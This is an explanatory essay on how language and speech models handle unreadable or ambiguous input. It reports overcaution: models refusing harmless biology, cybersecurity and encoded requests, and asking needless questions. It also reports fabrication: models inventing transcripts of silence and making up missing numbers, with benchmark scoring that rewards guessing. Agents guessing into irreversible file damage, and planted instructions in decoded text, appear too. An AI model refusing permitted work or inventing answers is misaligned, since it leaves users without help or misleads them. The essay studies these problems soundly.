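Invented text is easiest to measure in recordings without speech, because any words in the transcript are errors. However, researchers first noticed the problem in recordings of real speakers. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, using recordings from AphasiaBank, a Carnegie Mellon collection of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

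The researchers divided the recordings into 13,140 ten-second segments and, on manual review, found invented text in 187 of them, or 1.4% (Healthcare Brew, 2024). About 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, for instance because they added violence or made false associations. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused for longer, a symptom of aphasia, so the 1.4% average understates the risk for the people whose speech was hardest to transcribe.

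Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper only sounds other than speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports their result for Whisper large-v3, which produced text for 40.3% of the inputs. The earlier study measured errors in recordings of people talking, so this result does not mean that Whisper had become worse.

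Much of the invented text was repetitive, including acknowledgements, phrases typical of subtitles, and words for animal noises. Barański and colleagues collected the most common phrases in a list, the "Bag of Hallucinations", to help software find and remove them. But people also say these things. If the list contains "thank you", a filter that checks only the transcript will delete a patient's real thanks along with the invented ones.

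*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that transcribing silence as a plausible sentence does more harm than returning an error message, because later programs cannot detect the mistake. Developers have trained other recognisers, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so a fault in Whisper can spread to them. The paper tests recognisers on 1,810 clips without speech, of which 600 are music, 42 are background room sound, and the rest are other noises.

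Newer models that accept a recording together with a written question can make the same mistake. *HalluAudio* (2026) prints the replies of eleven models that were asked what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech. Six of them invented a sentence. GPT-4o's audio version produced a remark about rising tuition costs, and Phi-4-Multimodal produced an appeal to subscribe for more videos. The paper marks only Step-Audio-2-Mini's report of white noise as correct, and not Kimi-Audio's "I don't know", although that reply would have misled nobody. These replies are to a single recording chosen as an illustration, so they don't give an error rate.

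*MISHAP-Bench* compared ten models in September 2026, including Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. All ten invented the most about music and the least about speech. The paper suggests that they follow a question's plausible wording without checking it against the sound. If a question asks what the violin plays, a model may describe a violin part in a piece for solo piano. Invention rates alone can be misleading. Qwen2.5-Omni had low rates for speech and other sounds, but it abstained on about three quarters of the knowledge questions in those categories.

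A fair test therefore has to count unnecessary refusals too. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* uses 100 questions about recordings. The speaker states the answer to 30 of them, a listener can infer the answer to another 30, and the recording does not settle the remaining 40. The set can therefore count both invented answers to those 40 and unnecessary refusals of the other 60. A separate set of 214 questions uses two versions of the audio with nearly the same audible content, so that any difference in the results comes from the sound. Both sets test whether a model notices missing information, not what it does with speech too unclear to make out.

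### Readable questions without an answer

Text benchmarks have a similar limit, because most of their unanswerable questions are legible. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not give the dog's weight. The researchers made others by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Another model classified the replies, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had checked.

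Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers and almost never on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama.

Training models to reason made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. When a maths problem was missing a number, the reasoning models often made one up and used it to calculate an answer. Letting one of them reason for longer generally made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

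The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution but fail to abstain when it has none. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, increased abstention without causing many unnecessary abstentions. So the models could recognise at least some unanswerable questions, but did not act on this by default. Kirichenko's team doubted that a prompt would fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

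The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and researchers have since tried to correct the weakness through training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the improvement in its title, using answerable and unanswerable questions of similar difficulty. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to answer "I don't know" in return for a reward stated in the prompt. To test how the size of the reward affects the model's responses, the researchers gave it 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, about 45% of them unanswerable, at each of four reward levels from 0.2 to 0.8.

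AbstentionBench covers unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. It has no category for unreadable input, so its results apply to unknown encodings only by analogy. The closest match is missing context, because a damaged text also has a gap that a model can fill with something plausible. *PhantomBench* (2026) offers another partial comparison, because a name garbled by the wrong decoder may look like a nonexistent concept or a rare real one. It tests models on nonexistent concepts and finds that their behaviour reliably predicts how they treat rare real ones.

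### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to how developers test models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Even a model with a 1% chance of being right gains an average of 0.01 points by guessing.

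The paper proposes deducting points for mistakes and stating the deduction in the question. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, the test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

Suppose that a model reads a smudged digit as 7, with a 60% chance of being right:

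| Deduction for a wrong answer | Threshold | Average score for answering "7" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so the scoring can favour a version that guesses.

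Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this incentive on four leading models of late 2025. They asked each model 4,326 factual questions, first normally and then with a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the difference between two of the published scores:

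| Model | Correct, normally | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But every model would score lower with the safeguard on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. When the researchers stated the scoring in each question, the safeguard improved the results of all four models. Without it, all four scored below zero when a mistake lost them three or nine points, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

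Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this method has a practical drawback. People rarely tell a model how bad a mistake would be for them, and this varies. A wrong guess about an acronym matters less than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry.

Models have since become much better at abstaining from factual questions. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100. When the test began, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54. The company had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, but this lowered most models' scores, so it does not explain the rise.

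The ranking of the models still depends on the score used. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply about 59% correct and only 5% wrong. It led on net score because it declined to answer far more of the questions it would have got wrong.

Such tests assume that each question has one intended meaning. Kalai and colleagues (2025) exclude errors that depend on something outside the prompt and the answer, such as when someone asks about phones but means landlines. Input with several plausible readings often has this problem. A model may have good grounds for reading "p�cheur" as "fisherman" and still be wrong, and one could find the error only by asking the sender or checking the original file.

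## What does it cost when a model refuses or asks instead of answering?

Asking the sender can settle what "p�cheur" means, but the sender has to stop and reply. If the model refuses, the sender gets nothing, like a reader whose browser replaces a harmless Korean page with a single �. Browser makers could accept that loss for the HZ encoding because hardly anyone still used it. People have many ordinary reasons to give a language model text that looks garbled or encoded, so refusing it would leave more of them without an answer.

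### Who sends text that looks garbled

Programmers see encoded text whenever they read the records that software keeps of its own activity. These logs often store words in a form that other programs can pass along safely. A programmer looking for a fault may paste in "café" in any of these forms:

| Form | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| `caf%C3%A9` | web addresses |
| `caf\u00e9` | JSON data |
| `Y2Fmw6k=` | Base64, which writes any bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols, for instance in e-mail attachments |
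| `63 61 66 C3 A9` | printouts of raw bytes |

All four are known formats that preserve the word exactly, and a reader can decode them with standard tools. But a person who saw the Base64 version would be unlikely to guess that it contains a French word.

Archivists have harder cases, such as Japanese messages in ISO-2022-JP from which some mail software removed the control characters. The opening of such a message may survive only as `$B$3$l$O(B`. Anyone who knows the encoding can restore the two missing ESC characters and read これは, "this is". A decoder that follows the label leaves the string unchanged, because without the ESC characters it is ordinary ASCII.

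Other people have a file that some program has decoded wrongly, such as a letter written in Russian in which the word мир has become Ð¼Ð¸Ñ€. In Myanmar, many people used to type in Zawgyi, a font-based encoding that uses Unicode's numbers for Burmese characters but gives some of them other meanings. Zawgyi text contains no �, so it passes a check for undecodable input, but software that expects standard Unicode displays it wrongly.

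People sometimes encode text on purpose. Geocachers, who use satellite navigation to find hidden containers, get hints in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet so that nobody reads the hint by accident. "Haqre gur orapu" means "under the bench". Someone who asks a model to decode it already knows the text is unreadable, so a reply that only says so doesn't help them.

### Why some languages would suffer more

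English text usually survives the wrong decoder, because nearly all of it is ASCII. If a program reads UTF-8 as windows-1252, the damage depends on the language:

| Language | Original | After the mistake | Letters damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | peace | peace | 0 of 5 |
| German | für | fÃ¼r | 1 of 3 |
| Russian | мир | Ð¼Ð¸Ñ€ | 3 of 3 |

A model that refused all garbled text would turn away many Russian speakers but few English speakers after the same program made the same mistake. Browser data also suggests that the burden is uneven, since use of the encoding menu in Firefox varied widely between countries and Firefox's encoding detector was more accurate for some languages than others.

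That evidence concerns browsers, and a model that can undo the mistake would remove much of the difference. But the model has to know the language to judge whether a repaired sentence makes sense. It will probably judge this worse in languages that were rare in its training text, which are often the ones whose writers have had the most trouble with encodings.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

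Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request that the model could have met. Most research on it concerns requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also contains 200 unsafe questions, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright.

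OR-Bench, published by Justin Cui and colleagues in 2024, applied the idea on a larger scale. The researchers had language models write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that still sounded alarming. Other models then removed any that seemed unsafe, leaving 80,000 prompts. A harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, contains about a thousand prompts that several leading models of the time had refused.

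The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, so it depends on which replies count as refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a program that compares the opening of each reply with a list of standard refusals. It counts the reply as a refusal if the similarity exceeds 0.6, whatever follows the opening. On 913 OR-Bench-Hard prompts, this method gave over-refusal rates of 1.33% for the small model Mistral-7B and 1.86% for SafeMoE-XL, the paper's own safety-trained system.

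Matching phrases is an easy way to count refusals, but it can overcount or undercount them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with judgements of the whole reply, using prompts from public refusal tests. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but the judged rate was 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and judgement gave 11.5%, because Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational style.

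The same paper distinguishes three ways a prompt can be refused. A classifier, a separate program that screens requests, may block the prompt before or while the model answers. The model may write a refusal itself, or a filter may remove the finished answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the 23.6% total.

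Teaching the model to recognise Base64 will not reduce refusals of encoded text if a classifier stops the request first.

### Where refusals stand in 2026

Over-refusal on general topics has become a small problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* describes the older over-refusal tests as close to saturated for the models it examined, so those tests now provide little information about these models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the two models' abilities and risks, Anthropic describes "very low rates of over-refusal" for prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

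Models still often refuse harmless requests in biology and cybersecurity. *RefusalBench* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 twelve benign questions about biological research, five times each, and the model refused 91.7% of the time. Twelve questions are a small sample, but the lower end of the paper's margin of error is still about 82%.

Across all its biology prompts, including borderline ones, *RefusalBench* found refusal rates of 97.2% for Opus 4.7, 80.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and under 1% for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro. A low rate is not necessarily good, because a model should perhaps refuse some of the borderline requests. The rates also depended on how the prompts were framed, and one change of framing raised Nova Pro's rate from 0.6% to 86.7%. If framing matters that much, results for legible questions are a poor guide to what a model does with the same questions in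 Base64.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes similar trouble for independent testers. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Most of those tasks were science questions.

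Switching to an older model inconveniences the user much less than a blank refusal. A commentator in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* defends the switch on these grounds, saying that it affects about 5% of a typical user's queries and that the realistic alternative is using the older model for everything. This argument applies only where a second model can do the job. It doesn't apply when a file contains � in place of a letter, because another model will receive the same �.

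Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. Anthropic expects them to keep blocking some benign uses because the model is better at cyberattacks and its classifiers still need work. According to its system card, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refuses more legitimate ones.

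### What the tests leave out

XSTest and OR-Bench test whether a model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Those prompts are all readable text, so a model could score perfectly on both tests and still reject every server log in Base64, which nobody can read until it is decoded.

The scoring would also miss some of these failures. A model might reply that the file "appears to be corrupted" and ask the user to send it again. This is a refusal for someone with only one copy of the file, but a phrase matcher may count it as an answer because it need not resemble a standard refusal.

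*RefusalBench* (2025), another benchmark with the same name, has a design that would suit encodings better. It gives a model a question and passages that should contain the answer, and the model must either answer or return a specific refusal code. For one of its two test sets, the researchers took 100 questions that all their leading models had answered correctly from intact passages, then altered the passages. The benchmark counts both false refusals, where the altered passage still supports an answer, and missed refusals, where it no longer does. An expert checked 180 alterations in each set and accepted 93.1% in one and 88.3% in the other.

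The same method could compare a readable passage with three altered versions: one in Base64, one with Ã© in place of é, and one with � in place of the letters that decide the answer. The first two still contain everything the model needs, so refusing them would be a mistake, but any answer to the third would be a guess. Because the model had already answered the question from the clean passage, a failure on the first two would come from the encoding.

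### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, describes how the model should behave. It treats failing to help as a real downside, though sometimes one worth accepting. It states that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe and that the risk of excessive caution is as real as the risk of harm or dishonesty.

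Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to consider the purpose behind them. If the business deploying Claude gives it ambiguous instructions, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation. Someone who pastes in Ð¼Ð¸Ñ€ and asks for a translation plainly wants the Russian word translated, so under this guidance Claude should repair the text before translating it.

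OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the document's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now need to do more than interpret specific instructions because they take more consequential actions.

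In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old. By this summary, a model faced with an ambiguous question should cover every reading if it can, check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed. Covering both readings of the heading "p�cheur" takes one line, "fisherman or sinner", but doing the same for hundreds of such words in a 50-page document would make the translation unreadable.

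The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This was only a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, which context can override without an explicit instruction. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Judging by its title, that section should also cover a model that can't read part of a file.

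October's revision includes a subsection on using context, such as earlier conversations and memories, as evidence of what a person wants. A user's week of questions about Soviet-era computing is a good reason to try KOI8-R before a Greek encoding. The Spec also limits such inferences. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because it replaces the person's judgement with its own. Silently repairing a damaged name could come close to this, since the user never learns that the model made a choice.

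OpenAI and Anthropic both separate reading text from obeying it. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes OpenAI's 2024 rules, which had the model treat instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool output as information, not as commands. Anthropic's constitution takes the same position on documents and search results. If a user shares an e-mail that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the instructions are there but not simply carry them out. Neither rule prevents the model from decoding a Base64 string in a log. If the string contains an order to delete files, the model can tell the user about the order without following it.

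The Spec and Anthropic's constitution differ most in how they guide a model through a case they don't mention. The Spec ranks its rules by who may override them, which makes it easier to predict who can change a default. For example, an archive could tell an OpenAI model always to ask before repairing a name, and that instruction would override a guideline. Anthropic relies more on Claude's character and judgement, and Mowshowitz thinks this contrast has widened. The constitution more directly supports a complaint about a needless refusal, because it counts the refusal itself as a downside.

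Neither text guarantees what a user will experience. Anthropic acknowledges on its *Claude's Constitution* page that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals. The constitution also shapes the model but not the separate classifier, which caused most of Opus 5's over-refusals on OR-Bench-Hard.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

A model can ask a useful question only if it detects that information is missing. The abstention experiments suggested that models often detect this and answer anyway. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) similarly reports that models given vague requests often choose one interpretation and produce confident wrong answers. Prompting them to ask did not solve this, because they either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

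*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the replies of research agents, models that search for sources and write reports, into three groups. Another model reads each reply and decides whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that the request was vague. For the unlabelled Russian bytes CD C9 D2, the three kinds of reply might look like this:

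| Group | Reply about the bytes CD C9 D2 |
|---|---|
| Asked | asks whether the first word should be мир or НЙТ |
| Stated an assumption | notes that it has read the file as KOI8-R, then translates it |
| Did not notice | translates one reading without comment |

The second reply takes a few seconds to read and lets the user correct the model. The third takes no extra time at first, but if the model has misread the input, the user may find out only after relying on the reply.

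### Whether asking improves the result

Asking helps, but usually not enough to make up for the missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews earlier tests of agents and concludes that vague instructions lower performance and that letting agents ask questions recovers part of the loss.

One of those tests, *LHAW* (2026), uses 285 versions of long tasks with some information removed. The agent can question a simulated user, a program that plays the person who set the task. Even with this help, agents performed worse than they did with the complete instructions.

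Poor questions may be part of the reason. A model that judged the questions found too little clarification in 26% of trials where an agent had asked something, and in 48% of trials that ended in failure. This does not prove that better questions would have prevented the failures, because a harder task could cause both the poor questions and the failure.

Li and colleagues tried to teach better questions through training. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps. A second model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it. The reward is

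log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

Suppose "p�cheur" is equally likely to mean "fisherman" or "sinner". The model asks whether the chapter is about the sea or about religion, and the reply raises the probability of the right word from 0.5 to 0.95. With natural logarithms, the reward is ln(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64. If the model asks for "more context" and learns only that the word is a heading, the probability stays at 0.5 and the reward is zero. A misleading reply would lower the probability of the right word and give a negative reward.

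This teaches the model how to ask but not when. To teach it when, Li's team adds a reward or penalty at the end that depends on whether the original request was ambiguous. The method needs training examples already labelled as clear or ambiguous. These would be easy to make for encodings, since a researcher who damages a clean text knows exactly which letters can no longer be recovered.

The person also has to be able to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines what makes a question answerable, using 700 software tasks with incomplete instructions. The agent may question a simulated user once, before it starts work. The paper also estimates how much each kind of information contributes to success, using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the effect of one kind over different combinations of the others.

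Senders may not know which encoding a file is in, as the users of Firefox's encoding menu showed, so it is a poor question for a model to ask. The model can show the sender both readings of the text instead. Nearly anyone who reads Russian can say whether the first word of a letter should be мир or НЙТ.

### How often users are troubled needlessly

In *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any. This figure leaves out trials without questions, so it is not the share of all tasks that GPT-5.2 interrupted needlessly. Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31% of the trials in which they asked questions, more often than the other models. Newer models have replaced both, but the results show that developers can err in either direction on the same tasks.

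*Asking What Matters* finds that extra questions can hurt the work as well as annoy the user. The replies add irrelevant or unusable material to the text the agent is working from, which cancels whatever the agent gains by asking. HiL-Bench, described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, therefore deducts points both for asking too much and for failing to consult a person when necessary.

The number of needless questions also depends on how rare ambiguous files are. Suppose an archive gives a model 1,000 files, 20 of which are ambiguous. The model notices 95% of the ambiguous files but also doubts 5% of the clear ones. It asks 19 useful questions and 49 needless ones, so 72% of its questions waste the archivist's time, even though it judged 95% of the files correctly. If half the files were ambiguous, the same model would ask 475 useful questions and 25 needless ones.

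### Agents with nobody to ask

An agent that converts those files overnight may get no reply to a question until morning. If it stops at the first doubtful file, the rest may stay unconverted until then, and if it guesses, it may damage files before anyone checks them. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that agents that act too early on vague instructions can make irreversible mistakes.

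In that paper's main example, the agent tries a tool, the attempt fails because information is missing, and a separate component asks the user a specific question. Waiting for a failure reduces needless questions, but it works poorly for encodings because the wrong decoder often reports no error. An agent that read a French file as KOI8-R would receive Cyrillic letters in place of the accented ones, with no warning.

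*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent report its doubts at every step, without waiting for something to fail. The agent gives one or more uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 along with its reasoning and next action. Some tasks have a label showing whether the goal was vague, and all have a record of success or failure, so researchers can check whether the scores identify vague goals or just difficult tasks. An agent converting files would need a similar distinction, because uncertainty about what a byte means calls for different help than uncertainty about what the archive wants.

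Some theoretical work suggests that a cautious agent can never stop asking questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must ask at a linear rate or risk catastrophe, so an agent that works twice as long needs about twice as many questions. The result matters most where one mistake can be disastrous, and decoding a file wrongly seldom is if the original survives.

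Both developers' texts give most weight to actions that an agent can't reverse. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for a person to reply can waste a lot of time. They want Claude to find a way to ask its question, or to make its choices visible and reversible, while it keeps working. But they think a pause before a destructive step is more likely to be worth the delay. In its October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask questions as appropriate. Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it.

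The 2026 Spec adds that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also lowered the rank of the rule on controlling side effects, so users can now override it. This made no practical difference, according to an AI model used in the comparison.

In the overnight conversion, the harm from a wrong guess depends largely on where the agent saves its work. If it decodes windows-1252 files as UTF-8 and overwrites the originals, every é permanently becomes �. If it saves the results in a new folder with a list of the encodings it assumed, the archivist can correct a bad guess in the morning by running the conversion again.

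## Should a model fail closed on ambiguous input?

Decoding errors are more serious when their effects can't be reversed, as when a patient receives the wrong dose, than when an archivist can rerun a bad conversion. Failing closed would prevent such errors. Security engineers have recommended it for decades, and some of their reasons apply to language models. But refusing also has drawbacks, and a model often has better options than refusing or guessing.

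### The case for refusing

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to deny access unless there is a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to E. Glaser in 1965. A designer who instead lists the cases to forbid will overlook some of them, and the system will let those through.

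They also noted that a faulty rule for granting permission tends to shut out someone who should get in, and people notice quickly. A faulty rule for forbidding access tends to let in someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Similarly, if a model refuses to translate a letter, the user knows at once, but a user who reads "fisherman" where the writer meant "sinner" may never find out.

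Their principle of keeping protection small and simple also favours refusal. A reviewer can check the replacement decoder's three steps in a minute, but nobody can read through a language model's billions of parameters to learn when it will read the bytes CD C9 D2 as мир. A rule such as "refuse any file that contains �" is easy to inspect and always behaves the same way.

Browser makers had a more specific reason to fail closed, which was that a site's filter and a visitor's browser could interpret the same input differently. A safety filter and a language model may also interpret the same text differently, so the filter could approve one reading while the model acts on another.

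A critic told van Kesteren that sites should run their security checks after converting text, when the decoder can no longer change its meaning. Van Kesteren agreed that this "should happen, sure", but said that in practice it doesn't. Browser makers can't fix other people's filters, so they have to make the browser safe without relying on them. A model's developer is in the same position if another company's software has checked the text first.

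However, one company often runs both the filter and the model. It can then check the decoded text, which is what the critic wanted websites to do. Saltzer and Schroeder's similar principle of "complete mediation" is that a system should check every access, and that its designers should be wary of relying on the saved result of an earlier check. The result of a check on text is also out of date, in a similar sense, once another program converts that text.

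### How far the browser comparison holds

A browser decides whether to use the replacement decoder by comparing the encoding label with a fixed list of six strings, without examining the text. Text usually reaches a model without a label, so the model has to judge each case by its content, and it will sometimes be wrong.

A defender of refusal could reply that this calls for a cruder test, because a fixed rule leaves less room for error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes systems in which a separate program screens each input before the model sees it. Such a screen is fairly simple to build, works with any model and shows why an input received no answer. But it often rejects the wrong inputs, because it has no information about where the model makes mistakes. For example, a screen that rejects any input containing � would block "caf�"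 but let Taylor's nine bytes through.

Another difference is that almost nobody needed HZ, while many people have good reasons to give a model garbled or encoded text. A developer could still refuse a particular format, and accept the rest, if a count showed that hardly anyone had an honest reason to send it, much as browsers refuse HZ but decode Shift_JIS. This justifies a short list of refusals based on evidence, but not refusing whatever looks unclear.

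A model can ask the user about ambiguous input, whereas a browser has no one useful to ask. But an agent working overnight may have no one to ask either. When someone is available, the agent should ask the person it is working for rather than the text's author, who may be an attacker and would then give whatever answer suits the attack. That person may know less about the text than its author does.

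The model can also refuse only part of a text. The replacement decoder has to blank the whole page, but a model can translate the legible paragraphs of a letter and mark the gaps. Even in security, a safe default doesn't have to block everything. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave.

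Partial refusal is risky because a gap can change the meaning of the text around it. The Russian words не ("not"), на ("on") and но ("but") all become �� when an application reads windows-1251 as UTF-8. A summary that skips the �� could report the opposite of what the writer said, so the model has to say where the gaps are and whether they matter.

Another difference is that a browser acts on a page as it reads it, running any `<script>` tag it finds. A model can read an instruction without following it, as OpenAI and Anthropic both want. Critics can fairly object that this behavior depends on training, which doesn't guarantee it, whereas a page reduced to a single � contains nothing to run.

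That objection is a good reason to limit the model's permissions as well as training it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the permissions it needs for its job. An agent that doesn't need to delete files wouldn't have permission to, so it couldn't delete them whatever input it read.

Browser makers could also expect authors to change, since WHATWG requires them to use UTF-8. The owner of a page that has turned into a single � can fix it by saving the page as UTF-8, but someone who inherits a box of floppy disks can't ask a dead relative to save the letters again. A refusal may still reach someone who can fix the cause, such as the developers of a chat application that chose the wrong decoder. However, the model could report that fault and translate the letter anyway.

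Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings", and that a designer who departs from one should make sure the resulting trouble is unimportant or under control. They also counted it as a security violation if an intruder prevents authorised people from using their own information. If a model refused every document containing a doubtful byte, anyone able to add such a byte to a document could block its authorised users in this way.

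### When a wrong answer costs more than none

Long before the web existed, engineers were studying when a machine should decline to read its input. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a paper on machines that read printed characters (reprinted in Agrawala 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). One use of these machines was reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. A magnetic head turned each character into an electrical signal, and the machine compared this signal with the ideal signal for every character it was built to recognize. If the print was worn, two characters might match about equally well.

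A simple machine could reject a character whenever the second-best match came too close to the best one. Chow looked for the best possible rule by assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake and to a rejection. The machine should then choose the reading, or the rejection, with the lowest expected penalty. Some mistakes could carry larger penalties than others. In Chow's example, reading a four as an asterisk might be less serious than reading it as a nine, presumably because a clerk would notice an asterisk in a sum of money.

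Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a machine should reject an input. In the wording of *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the machine abstains when the "conditional expected risk exceeds the reject cost", meaning that the expected penalty for answering that particular input is greater than the penalty for abstaining.

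To apply this to a language model, let p be the probability that its preferred reading is right, W the cost of a wrong reading and R the cost of refusing. A right reading costs nothing, so guessing costs (1 − p)W on average. The model should guess rather than refuse when

(1 − p)W < R

or, put another way, when p is greater than 1 − R/W. If a wrong reading costs four times as much as a refusal, the threshold is 75%. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed has the same threshold when a mistake loses three points, because a wrong answer then leaves a model four points worse off than a right one, and an "I don't know" leaves it one point worse off.

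If a wrong reading does no more harm than a refusal, the threshold is zero or below, and the model should always guess. Both harms can vary by input, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for rejection does too. Refusing a damaged file does little harm if the sender can attach a better copy, but a great deal if the file is the only copy of a grandmother's letter.

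### Adding a question

Chow's machine could only read a character or reject it, but a model can also ask. Let A be the cost of asking, which is mostly the other person's time, and q the probability of a useful reply, meaning one that settles the reading. If the reply is useless, the model is back where it started and takes the cheaper of guessing and refusing. The average cost of asking is therefore

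A + (1 − q) × min(R, (1 − p)W)

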